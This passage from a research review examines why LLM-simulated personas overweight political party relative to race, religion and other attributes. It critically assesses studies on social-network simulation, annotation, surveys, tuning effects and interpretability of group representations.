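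No version of the persona matched the human data on every measure. Once enough statements had been removed for simulated Democrats to follow Republicans at a realistic rate, the gap in warmth was smaller than among real respondents. The removals also made simulated Republicans more reluctant than simulated Democrats to follow opponents. Halberstam and Knight's data have a similar asymmetry, but a more recent field experiment on Twitter found that both parties prefer their own side equally.

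The evidence about content is weaker. Michailidis and colleagues measured the correlation between how partisan users are and how many reposts they receive, and it fell as they removed statements from the personas. But the correlation was small to begin with. In Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform it was 0.09, so partisanship explained less than 1% of the variation in reposts. It also describes the users who wrote popular posts rather than the posts themselves, so it can't establish that the content became more moderate.

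### Public biographies and internal personas

Each simulated user has an internal persona, which is included in every prompt used to choose the user's actions, and a public biography of at most 140 characters, which other users see when deciding whether to follow them. Michailidis and colleagues first removed the partisan statements only from the biographies, and then from both texts.

In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) report that in an earlier version of the experiment, removing partisan statements from the biographies alone produced no statistically significant change in any network measure. The large changes came only when they also removed the statements from the internal personas.

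One reason may be that users see an author's biography only after reposting one of that author's posts, when most of the selection has already happened. In Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform, users followed the author after about 74% of reposts, and hiding biographies altogether only reduced this to 69%. Posts also reveal their authors' politics, because a user's internal persona influences which headlines they share and what they write in the comment.

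The experiment has no condition with edited personas and intact biographies, so the biographies may matter once the internal personas are less partisan. If so, a user with no stated party would still avoid an author whose biography states one.

### Party compared with gender, age, race and religion

Because this design removes only political statements, it doesn't measure how much race or religion affects who follows whom. Anyone with the data from the existing runs could get a first estimate by computing the E–I index by race or religion instead of party. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues compared the attributes directly in a slightly older paper, *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (2024). Homophily is people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves. The researchers asked models to choose friends for 50 personas, each with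 a gender, age, race, religion and party.

Their main results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. In the "local" method, the model takes the part of one persona at a time and picks friends from a list of the others. The "sequential" method adds how many friends each person already has. For each attribute, Chang and colleagues calculated

$$H = \frac{\text{observed share of ties between different groups}}{\text{share expected if ties were random}}$$

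so lower values mean stronger homophily. For age they used the average age difference between friends instead of groups, which makes that row less comparable with the others. The last column has the values they derived from studies of real people.

| Attribute | Local | Sequential | Real networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81–1.04 |
| Race | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17–0.44 |
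| Religion | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.44–0.69 |
| Age | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.59–0.60 |

Party has by far the strongest effect in the model, stronger than on Twitter. Race and religion have much less effect than in real networks, where race matters more than almost anything else. The five other models Chang and colleagues tried were even more partisan than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and the large Llama 3.1 model produced no cross-party friendships at all, so their networks split into two separate halves.

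The real figures for race and religion partly reflect whom people get to meet. People make friends in divided neighborhoods, schools and churches, while the model chooses from a list on which everyone is equally available. A model could therefore underestimate racial homophily without giving race too little weight in choosing friends. Unequal opportunity can't explain the result for party, though, because it also raises political homophily among real people, and the model's is still higher.

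Chang and colleagues ran several checks on the role of party:

- They shuffled the attributes among the personas, so that party no longer went together with race or religion. Party remained the strongest influence.
- They gave the model one attribute at a time. Every attribute had a stronger effect alone than in the full persona, and party still had the strongest.
- They combined party with one other attribute. Party always won, but the other attribute usually kept more of its effect than it had in the full persona. This looks more like gradual dilution than a complete loss of the second attribute.
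- They asked the model to explain each choice. Party appeared in 86.7% of the explanations, religion in 43.0%, age in 21.8%, race in 12.1% and gender in 7.3%. These explanations are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the other checks.

Adding "Pay attention to all demographics" to the prompt made no significant difference.

Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, repeated the experiment with three GPT-4.1 models. Party dominated under three of four prompting methods. Age came first under the fourth, in which the model builds the whole network in one answer. This exception is doubtful because they scored each attribute by how many times more often friends share it than they would by chance. With 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, about half of all pairs share a party by chance, so party's score can't exceed roughly 2. Age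 groups are presumably smaller, which would give age a higher maximum score. Party's lead under the other three methods is more convincing because party came first despite its lower maximum.

A simulated network can have a realistic amount of political sorting and still connect the wrong people. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) used five language models to build networks from 100 survey respondents, who had reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats and Republicans on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Past vote again divided the networks more than gender, race, education or religion did, but the models made different errors. The two Llama models and the larger Qwen model mostly separated the parties too much, while Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model gave nearly everyone, including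 Republicans, too few Republican friends.

Tonin and colleagues also compared pairs of networks from the same model that had almost the same overall political sorting. The same persona's exposure to a party could differ between the two networks by as much as a full point on average. So a cross-party rate near 21.5% doesn't guarantee that Michailidis and colleagues' simulated users have realistic contacts. The average could be right even if moderate Democrats followed too many Republicans and committed Democrats followed too few.

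However, their conversion to the survey scale probably exaggerates the separation, because they count up to 20% Republican friends as "none" and more than 80% as "all". A respondent with one Republican friend in ten would presumably not answer "none".

### Positions recorded without their importance

Michailidis and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the influence of partisan statements. Surveys ask everyone for a position on every question, including people who rarely think about the subject, and usually don't record how much they care. The persona then repeats each position in every prompt. A respondent who mentioned a party once in an interview becomes a simulated user with "You are a strong Democrat" attached to every decision about what to repost. In older simulations that represent opinions as numbers, the researcher decides how much each opinion counts, whereas with a written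 persona this depends on the model.

One detail of the ablation supports this. Removing the party label produced the largest change, even though the persona still stated whom the person had voted for. Someone slightly liberal who voted for Joe Biden is very probably a Democrat, so this step removed little information. It did remove a direct statement of identity, which a model could easily treat as an instruction.

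But the explanation is incomplete, because race and religion are standing statements too. In Chang and colleagues' personas, each attribute was only a word or two, yet party had several times the effect of the others, so something else must give political statements extra weight.

A test with soccer supports the same conclusion. Michailidis and colleagues randomly added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political division did not decrease in any version of the persona. Division between soccer lovers and haters grew as the researchers removed the political statements, which is consistent with the idea that the remaining statements gain influence. But it soon leveled off and stayed well below the political division. The test used only one sentence on one topic, and a feed of news headlines probably gives users few chances to disagree about soccer.

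The survey also gives some information about what matters to respondents. The personas include the problems that respondents consider most important, and the love and hate statements come from extreme ratings, which people are more likely to give when they care. Those statements had no visible effect on who followed whom.

Researchers could run a first test with the existing data. The personas draw on survey questions about political engagement, so the test could compare respondents who have the same party and ideology but differ in how involved they are. If missing importance is the problem, full personas should exaggerate partisanship most for the least involved people and be fairly accurate for the most involved. The comparison would have to account for less involved people starting with smaller gaps in warmth, which leaves more room for exaggeration.

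A better test needs a new survey that asks respondents how much each of their identities and opinions matters to them. Researchers could add these ratings to the personas and compare the results with those from personas whose ratings were shuffled among respondents. If only the correct ratings improve the match with each respondent's own answers and contacts, importance was the missing information. If the shuffled ratings work equally well, softer wording is enough. Bang and colleagues drew levels of political engagement at random, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

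Michailidis and colleagues suggest building personas from interviews, in which people mostly bring up what matters to them. Interviews may well produce better simulations, but they would test the explanation poorly because they also add a lot of other information about the person.

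## Whether adding or choosing attributes restores their influence

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still rewrite the persona by adding attributes, choosing ones that suit the question, or using a name to hint at an attribute. Simpler fixes have not worked. Telling models to combine both identities didn't help, and writing stable disagreements into the persona weakened the influence of party without strengthening that of race or age. Most of the evidence on adding and choosing attributes concerns accuracy, which can improve without any neglected attribute gaining influence.

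### Personas for rating texts

Many of these experiments use text labelling, in which people called annotators rate how toxic, polite or positive a text is. Annotators from different groups sometimes rate the same text differently, so a persona might help a model predict their ratings.

Fröhling and colleagues summarize two early results. Giorgi and colleagues, in *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors in Personas* (2024), described personas by age, gender, race, political ideology and substance use. Ideology seemed to drive the persona's effect, and gender mattered least. Hu and Collier, in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), found that annotators' attributes usually explain less than 10% of the variation in their ratings. Even at 10%, the best linear prediction from those attributes would have a correlation of only about 0.32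 (√0.10) with the ratings. The attributes most correlated with the ratings also improved the models' predictions most.

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every possible combination of attributes on five tasks, with five small open models. Depending on the task, they had between five and nine attributes. For four of the tasks they measured agreement with the annotators by weighted kappa:

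$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which the model chose rating $i$ and the annotator chose $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their ratings were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Being off by two points counts four times as much as being off by one. The emotion task has no ordered scale, so its figures are accuracy.

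Each cell below gives the result with no attributes, with the best single attribute, and with all of them.

| Task | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.23 / 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.16 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.32 / 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.40 |
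| Politeness | 0.37 / 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.35 / 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.37 / 0.37 |
| Offensiveness | 0.25 / 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.26 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Emotion | 0.73 / 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.61 / 0.60 |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes. The full set always produces lower agreement than the best single attribute, but it clearly improves on the empty persona in four cases (Qwen on toxicity, Gemma on politeness, and Qwen and Mistral on emotion), so their conclusion that the full set never helps is too strong.

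But comparing the full set with the best single attribute favors the single attribute, because it is picked from five to nine candidates and the full set is only one persona. The full set does better than the average single attribute in 14 of the 25 cases, including all five models on toxicity. The peak at one to three attributes has the same problem, because it comes from the best result at each length, and on toxicity there are 56 possible sets of three attributes but only one set of all eight. Sentiment is the only task on which the full persona does worse than the average single attribute in every model. I would not conclude from the other tasks that length itself does harm.

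On some tasks it hardly mattered which attribute the persona stated. Mistral's accuracy on emotion rose from 48% with the empty prompt to between 56% and 61% with any of the seven attributes, including the father's occupation. Llama's agreement on politeness fell from 0.35 to between 0.24 and 0.28 with any of the five attributes. The likely reason is that adding a persona changes the task from rating the text to judging how a certain person would rate it. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used a better control, comparing real attributes with placebos such as "you are an annotator who lives in house number 5". It still found notable effects of gender, race and age on politeness and offensiveness ratings.

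### Whether the helpful attributes are the predictive ones

For each task and model, Kamruzzaman and colleagues ranked attributes by how well they predict human ratings and by how much they help the model. The rank correlations ran from −0.60 to 0.57, and none of the 25 was statistically significant. The two rankings should be similar if models use attributes as people's ratings suggest. On toxicity, the importance of religion was the best predictor of human ratings. LGBTQ status and political affiliation were the two worst, but both helped Qwen and Mistral, and LGBTQ status was the most helpful single attribute for each model.

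The lack of significance is weak evidence because two of the tasks have only five attributes, so only a perfect match between the rankings could be significant. The toxicity result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the word "heterosexual" pushed Qwen toward lower ratings. About 82% of the annotators were heterosexual and 52% of the ratings were "not at all toxic", so this would improve Qwen's agreement even if it had learned nothing about how straight and gay annotators differ. Its exact matches did rise from 21% to 39%.

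Kamruzzaman and colleagues propose instead that an attribute helps when its groups react similarly to the same words. On sentiment, the words that raised women's ratings tended to lower men's, and they argue that no single persona can fit both groups. But each prompt names only one gender, so no persona has to fit both. Stating the annotator's gender should help when men and women react in opposite ways, provided the model has learned how their reactions differ. Gender barely changed agreement on this task, which suggests that the models haven't learned these differences.

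### One attribute compared with two

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared one-attribute and two-attribute personas in 23 open models. The personas used gender, age, race and education, and the models rated offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales. The score compares the model's distribution of ratings with the real group's. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls as more ratings would have to move, or move farther, to make the two distributions match.

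Among the 12 instruction-trained models, adding a persona improved the average score of five, left two unchanged and lowered the other five. For Black annotators the score fell by 0.033, so the models matched them better when the prompt didn't mention race. When the persona also included gender, the score fell by 0.036 for Black women and 0.019 for Black men. On offensiveness, it fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. A drop of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about 35% of the ratings one step further from the real ones.

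Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that two-attribute personas sharpen the harm, but this is true for Black women and not for Black men. They also observe that the effects aren't additive, since 0.074 and 0.035 would sum to 0.109. This is little evidence for or against collapse, because each score measures the distance to a different group's ratings, so the scores could fail to add even if the model added its shifts perfectly.

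The average ratings are more informative. Occhipinti and colleagues report how far each persona moved them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the real group's ratings are from the average annotator's. Subtracting one group's figure from another's removes any shift common to all personas.

| Difference in average rating | Real annotators | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
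| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 |

Race affects offensiveness ratings more than gender does, both among people and in the models, but the models exaggerate the effect of race by half and show a gender gap that the human ratings don't. On politeness they get the racial gap backwards, and on intimacy they get it nearly right, so no single adjustment to the weight of race could correct all three. The human figures are rough, however, because only 251 people rated offensiveness, of whom perhaps 30 were Black.

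Better scores don't necessarily mean a model has captured a group's view, either. Without a persona, the models rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. Personas tended to raise the ratings, and the more a persona raised them, the more the score improved (a correlation of 0.75). But only five of the 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction that the real group differs from the average. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting an error the models made for everyone.

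### Eight attributes in an American survey

Taday Morocho and colleagues found similarly mixed results in surveys when they compared personas with eight attributes to no persona attributes. Qwen3-4B's share of exact matches rose from 39.1% to 39.8%, while Llama-2-13B's hardly changed. Neither overall change is statistically significant, although they write in their summary that personas significantly reduce performance in many cases.

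Confidence in the United Nations was one of the few questions where results changed a lot. The persona produced more exact matches in both models, but the average distance between simulated and real answers fell only for Qwen, so Llama's remaining errors must have been at least as large as before.

The effects on groups are small but follow a pattern. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

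| Group | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education | 32.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Low income | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| Unemployed | 34.7 | 36.5 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Black | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| White | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Higher education | 38.4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |

The persona helped most where the model's default answers fitted worst. Occhipinti and colleagues found the opposite for offensiveness. None of these changes is significant on its own, and the lower-education group has only 45 people. Some of the larger swings that Taday Morocho and colleagues stress are close to meaningless because they come from even smaller groups. Qwen's six-point gain for farm owners, for example, is based on four respondents.

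These personas also left out party and ideology, though many of the questions concern politics, immigration and trust in institutions. The eight attributes may have helped so little because others would have been more relevant to the questions.

### Choosing attributes for each question

Fröhling and colleagues tested this possibility by building a different persona for every question. They used the American and German general social surveys and the World Values Survey samples from the same two countries. From each survey they took 20 questions, half with nearly unanimous answers and half with very divided ones. Six open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, then answered as each respondent, with five attributes chosen in one of six ways:

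- the five survey answers most correlated with the answer to the target question
- the five most useful to a random forest, a statistical method that predicts the answer by combining many decision trees
- the five questions closest in meaning to the target, according to a numerical measure of text similarity
- the five questions on which respondents vary most, whatever the target
- five that the language model picked from the full list
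- the five to which the language model gave the highest importance scores, rating each question separately

An "attribute" here can be almost any other survey answer, including an opinion. Fröhling and colleagues removed duplicates of the target question and did not allow any of the 20 target questions as attributes.

The two statistical methods did best, with simple correlation first. The language models' own choices did worse, especially the importance scores. Their choices were also unstable. The large Llama model's most frequent choice appeared in about 57% of repeated runs, compared with about 15% for the smallest models. A model's statement about what matters needn't reflect what influences its answers, although Fröhling and colleagues had hoped that a model could identify which attributes it could use.

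Choosing attributes by correlation also worked better than choosing them by closeness in meaning. This fits the European results, in which equal treatment sounds relevant to redistribution but does little to predict people's answers. A researcher who picks attributes because they sound relevant could therefore make that error worse.

The success of correlation seems to conflict with what Kamruzzaman and colleagues found, but their candidates were all background attributes, most of them probably weak predictors. Choosing among weak predictors can't matter much. Fröhling and colleagues could choose from hundreds of survey answers, some of which must be closely related to the target.

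### When personas help

With personas, the models reproduced answers to divided questions better than answers to nearly unanimous ones, but without personas the order was reversed. The divided questions include whether economic differences between Black and white Americans are mainly due to discrimination, and the nearly unanimous ones include whether people would object to neighbors of a different religion. On nearly unanimous questions, the model's default answer is usually the majority's, and a persona can pull it away. Still, every selection method beat having no persona on average. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as the Llama models on the German general social survey.

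Part of this advantage may come from variety alone. Without a persona, the model receives the same prompt for every respondent and tends to repeat one answer, which is a poor match for an evenly divided population. Almost any set of differing personas would spread the answers out. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test randomly chosen attributes, which would have shown how much the selection contributes.

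Their measure also compares only population totals, where errors about different groups can cancel out. If half the population were religious, a model that swapped the views of religious people and everyone else would still get a perfect score. A good score therefore doesn't show that a chosen attribute has the right influence, or even that it shifts answers in the right direction.

Selection by correlation also needs real answers to the target question, which a researcher asking a new one doesn't have.

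### How many attributes to include

Fröhling and colleagues review studies with mixed results on whether longer personas work better. Hwang and colleagues found that the three past opinions closest in meaning to a question worked as well as a much longer persona with demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details, such as a favorite color, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with correct answers. But Xie and colleagues found that simulated survey data became more realistic as they added attributes. The number of extra attributes probably matters less than what they add to the ones already in the persona.

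### Names in place of labels

A persona can also suggest an attribute without stating it, as "Ms. Garcia" does for a Hispanic woman. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared surnames with explicit labels in five open models. Titles such as "Ms." indicated gender, so the names mainly left race implicit.

The models first wrote self-descriptions, and Lutz and colleagues counted the words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, such as "heritage" or "resilience". This count measures fairly directly how strongly an attribute affects the text. Using names instead of explicit labels lowered it in all five models. Names also nearly eliminated the labels' side effect of making models write in languages other than English. OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions mainly in another language when a third-person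 prompt used the label "Hispanic", and none when it used a Hispanic surname.

Survey answers are a better test of whether the weaker effect is also more accurate. On 100 Pew questions, the best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of 0.14 from real groups' answers with either names or labels, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Presenting the labels as a person's replies to an interviewer reduced the distance to 0.12, but the same format didn't help with names. Lutz and colleagues recommend names partly because they improve the match with real opinion, but this model's results don't support that. Giorgi and colleagues also found that explicit attributes worked better than names.

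Names may reduce stereotypes simply because they are weaker and less certain cues. The models sometimes assumed that surnames common among Black Americans belonged to people in France. In a persona that also states a political party, replacing "Black" with a surname would probably further reduce the influence of race, which models already tend to ignore. Lutz and colleagues varied only race and gender, so they didn't test this.

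### Attributes that have to appear together

Choosing attributes well can fix a persona that lacks the information a question depends on. Leaving out party can also keep it from dominating. But party is often a real predictor, and removing it can shift its influence to another attribute, as happened on the immigration questions when Suchecki and Florès withheld the leading values from European personas.

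Selection is least useful when an answer depends on two attributes. To simulate Black Democrats' views on same-sex marriage, the persona has to state both race and party, and the model's weighting of the two affects the answer. None of these studies measured whether better selection changes those weights. Fröhling and colleagues could check this with the answers they already have by computing how much of the variation each chosen attribute explains in the simulated answers and in the same people's real answers. If these shares match no more closely for attributes chosen by correlation than for those chosen by other methods, selection has improved the overall results without correcting the weights.

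## Where the imbalance arises in training and inside the network

Choosing better attributes changes the information in a persona, but how much each attribute affects the answers still depends on the model. Preference tuning is an obvious possible cause of the imbalance. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then tune it with example answers and judgments about which answers are better. Tuning could easily teach a model to avoid generalizing about race or religion, and the model might then ignore those attributes in a persona.

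### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this with two open models whose developers released both base and tuned versions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: the base version with a plain-text prompt, the tuned version with the same prompt, and the tuned version in its usual chat format. The plain-text prompt imitates a database of survey records, with two completed records, about weather forecasts and commuting, followed by an unfinished one that stops where the new group's answers should begin. For Mistral-7B, they compared the base and tuned versions on two survey waves, using only the plain-text prompt.

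The table shows, in percentage points, how far each model's retention of race and religion falls short of their importance among real people. The last column gives the smallest change that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| | Base model | Change after tuning | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, race | −10.8 | +0.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama, religion | −5.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, race | −7.3 | −1.2 | 5.8 |
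| Mistral, religion | −3.6 | +1.9 | 5.3 |

Switching Llama to the chat format changed the figures by less than half a point. The base models already under-retain both attributes, so tuning can't be the main cause in Llama, though it could still have a moderate effect. The confidence interval for race in Llama runs from −3.5 to +4.7, so tuning might have removed more than two-fifths of the shortfall without the test detecting it. The Mistral result for religion is nearly uninformative because the smallest detectable change is larger than the shortfall.

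The comparison doesn't establish Rennard and Xypolopoulos's conclusion that the models learned to suppress race and religion from their training text. If race is the more important attribute in 60.8% of contests, a model that keeps it half the time will have a shortfall of 10.8 points without suppressing it. The base models' choices between attributes may depend little on which is more important. Running the contests between steering vectors on the base models would help to distinguish this possibility from suppression.

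The result also covers only two families of small open models. Nobody outside the companies can repeat it for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, because their base versions aren't public. The published shifts concern race and religion, so tuning might still strengthen the influence of party.

Tuning can also make answers less varied without changing which attribute dominates. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) links both post-training and further training on survey data to a loss of variation between cultures. On one World Values Survey question that divided real people, GPT-4o's answers did not vary at all. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes that the studies reporting similar output for different identities examined mainly or only post-trained models. Comparing base and tuned versions could therefore show that tuning has a large effect on variety but none on the balance between race and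 party.

### Recall of published survey tables

If the imbalance predates tuning, models may have learned it from published survey tables, which rarely give figures for combined groups such as Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos offer four arguments against the idea that collapse comes from models recalling such tables.

The best argument is the test already described, in which collapse was no more common where GPT-4o-mini's single-attribute answers were most accurate. However, even the most accurate third of answers may contain little memorized material, in which case there would be no pattern to find. The test also compares raw win rates. Errors are smaller where the model is accurate, so random variation matters more there, and the same win rate could reflect a different degree of collapse.

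They also argue that the models are too inaccurate to be copying. GPT-4o-mini's answers for one attribute are off by 21.2 points on average, while two random halves of a real group differ by only 7.9. Leaving out the "refused" option lowers the model's error to 16.8. These errors are strong evidence against exact copying, but a model with only a vague memory that Republicans favor some option would also give inaccurate answers.

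They argue, less convincingly, that recalled tables couldn't explain why models neglect race and religion in particular. But news coverage may well report poll results by party or age more often than by religion, and a model would then recall the more familiar figures.

I find the remaining argument the least convincing. The base models have the same shortfalls with a prompt that doesn't resemble OpinionQA, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos take this as evidence against memorization. But a base model has already seen most of the text in which the tables could appear, so if memorization caused the shortfalls, base models would have them too. Models can also recall information in a different format from the one they learned it in.

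Literal copying is therefore unlikely, but the imbalance could still come from training text that mostly describes groups one attribute at a time. A model would then learn what Republicans think and what Black Americans think, with few examples of what Black Republicans think. Newly written survey questions would test memorization better, because no tables for them could exist. The contests between steering vectors would work on these questions without a new survey.

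### Comparing groups inside the model with groups in the survey

The neglected attribute may never reach the model's internal state, or it may reach it and have little influence on the answer. Robbani examined Mistral-7B for evidence of both, using 169 groups that each combine two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The method works as follows:

1. For every two groups with the same pair of attributes, calculate how different their real answers are, averaged over up to 300 Pew questions. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how many answers would have to move and how many steps along the scale.
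2. Give the model a prompt that states a group's identity, and record its internal activity after the last word. Calculate the distance between the recordings for every two groups.
3. Compare the two lists of distances with a rank correlation:

$$\rho = \text{Spearman}\left(D^{\text{real}}_{ij},\; D^{\text{model}}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between groups $i$ and $j$. A high correlation means that groups with more similar opinions are closer together inside the model.

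Robbani did this at 1,089 places in the network, most of them attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. With so many candidates, some would match the survey by chance, so Robbani also chose heads using some of the prompts or groups and tested them on the rest. One head in layer 11 of 32 matched real opinion to some extent for all six pairs of attributes.

The table gives the correlation for prompts that state only an identity and for prompts that also include a survey question. The last column gives p-values for an intervention described in the next subsection, and a lower value means a clearer effect.

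| Attributes | Identity only | With a question | p-value of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.234 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.150 |
| Race and party | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.114 |
| Race and ideology | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.267 |

When the prompt contains only an identity, the model represents political and socio-economic groups much better than groups defined by race and religion. Survey noise can't explain this difference, because simulated repeat surveys gave almost identical distances between groups. Similarity between the words themselves explains part of it. Levels of education and income have a natural order, and a small text-similarity model with no information about opinion already correlated with the survey at 0.64 for this pair. After Robbani controlled for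 word similarity, the head's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for education and income, but was still 0.59 for age and party.

The representation of race and religion also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. At the head that matched this pair best, the correlation was 0.16 with one prompt and 0.45 with another. The same pair was the weakest in Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer open model from Alibaba, and in two versions of it given extra training to simulate human behavior. Ten billion tokens of this training barely changed the correlations.

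But the order changes when the prompt contains a question, as it would in a real simulation. Race and religion then have the highest correlation of the six pairs, and education and income have the lowest. So these correlations don't show that models neglect race and religion because they represent them poorly.

### Swapping identities

Robbani then tested whether these internal differences affect the answers. The simplest test replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's answer came to the new group's real answers. The average gain was about 0.004, under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. A second estimate on other questions gave 3.2% for the base model and 3.9% for the tuned version. In one example, real people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, while swapping the identity moved the model's answer by 1.7.

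The average gain measures accuracy, and correct movements can cancel out, so it can be near zero even when the answers do move. Robbani takes it as a sign that they hardly move. Suppose that 50% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, while the model predicts 80% and 90%, which gets the difference between the groups exactly right. Changing the persona's group from A to B moves the model's answer from 80% to 90%, which is 10 points further from B's true figure. Changing it from B to A moves the answer from 90% to 80%, which is 10 points closer to A's. The average gain is zero, although both changes had the right size and direction.

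Another of Robbani's tests doesn't have this problem. It ranks the groups on each question by predicted opinion and compares that ranking with the real one, so an error that shifts every group equally has no effect. The correlations were only 0.06 to 0.11, when sampling noise in the survey would allow 0.81 to 0.86. This is good evidence that Mistral-7B's answers barely follow real group differences, however much they change from group to group.

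The size of the swap effect varied between pairs of attributes. Three pairs include race, so their other attributes can be roughly compared. In the base model, swapping race and ideology produced an effect of 9.2% of the error, compared with 3.6% for race and party and 1.2% for race and religion. This suggests that an ideology label changes Mistral's answers more than a party label does, but doesn't establish it, because the groups and questions differ and the accuracy measure may miss some changes in the answers.

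For the intervention in the table, Robbani runs the model on a prompt about group A but replaces the output of all 32 attention heads in one layer with what those heads produced for group B. The replacement applies only where the prompt states the identity. If that layer carries the identity information the model uses, the answer should move toward group B's real answers.

At layer 11, only race and ideology had an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, and that effect recovered 42% of the effect of swapping the whole identity. Education and income had no detectable effect at any layer, although their correlation with a prompt that states only an identity was among the highest. Evidently, a model can represent groups well internally without using that representation.

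Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because each pair of attributes had only 12 pairs of groups, the accuracy measure allows correct movements to cancel out, and a model could use information that it stores in several layers at once. Nobody has repeated the intervention on another model.

It also swaps both attributes together in most cases, so it can't show which one dominates. A more useful version would start with a Black Republican persona and substitute the network activity recorded for a White Republican, then the activity recorded for a Black Democrat. If swapping party changed the model's answer and swapping race didn't, researchers could look for the layer where race stops having an effect.

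### Political directions and scattered racial information

Party or ideology may be influential because models represent politics in an unusually simple way. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three chat models, each with about seven billion parameters, to write statements as 552 American politicians. They then used the activity of single attention heads to predict each politician's score on a liberal-conservative scale based on votes in Congress. Predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the actual scores, compared with 0.15 when the scores were shuffled.

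The same heads also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, so their activity reflected more than recall of politicians' names. When Kim and colleagues pushed the activity of these heads in the conservative direction, the models' essays became more conservative. The strength of the push correlated with the essays' slant at 0.38 to 0.61, depending on the model.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used tweets by members of Congress to find a similar direction in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing the model one way along this direction made it complete "Medicare for All would" with praise, and pushing it the other way produced criticism.

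Information about race may be more scattered. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes race and ethnicity as spread across many internal units, in ways that differ between models. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), altering a model's internal information about race changed its credit decisions, but a search found no individual features that represent race. Either the information was spread over many features or the search was too coarse.

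A single political direction could be easier for later layers to use than scattered racial information, which would help explain why politics often dominates. But these studies used different models, tasks and methods, and the credit experiment shows that scattered information can still affect decisions. Kim and colleagues did not examine class or gender, and they did not test politicians' identities against a second stated attribute. A direct test would use the same method to locate the representations of party and race in one model, then alter each by a comparable amount while the persona states both.

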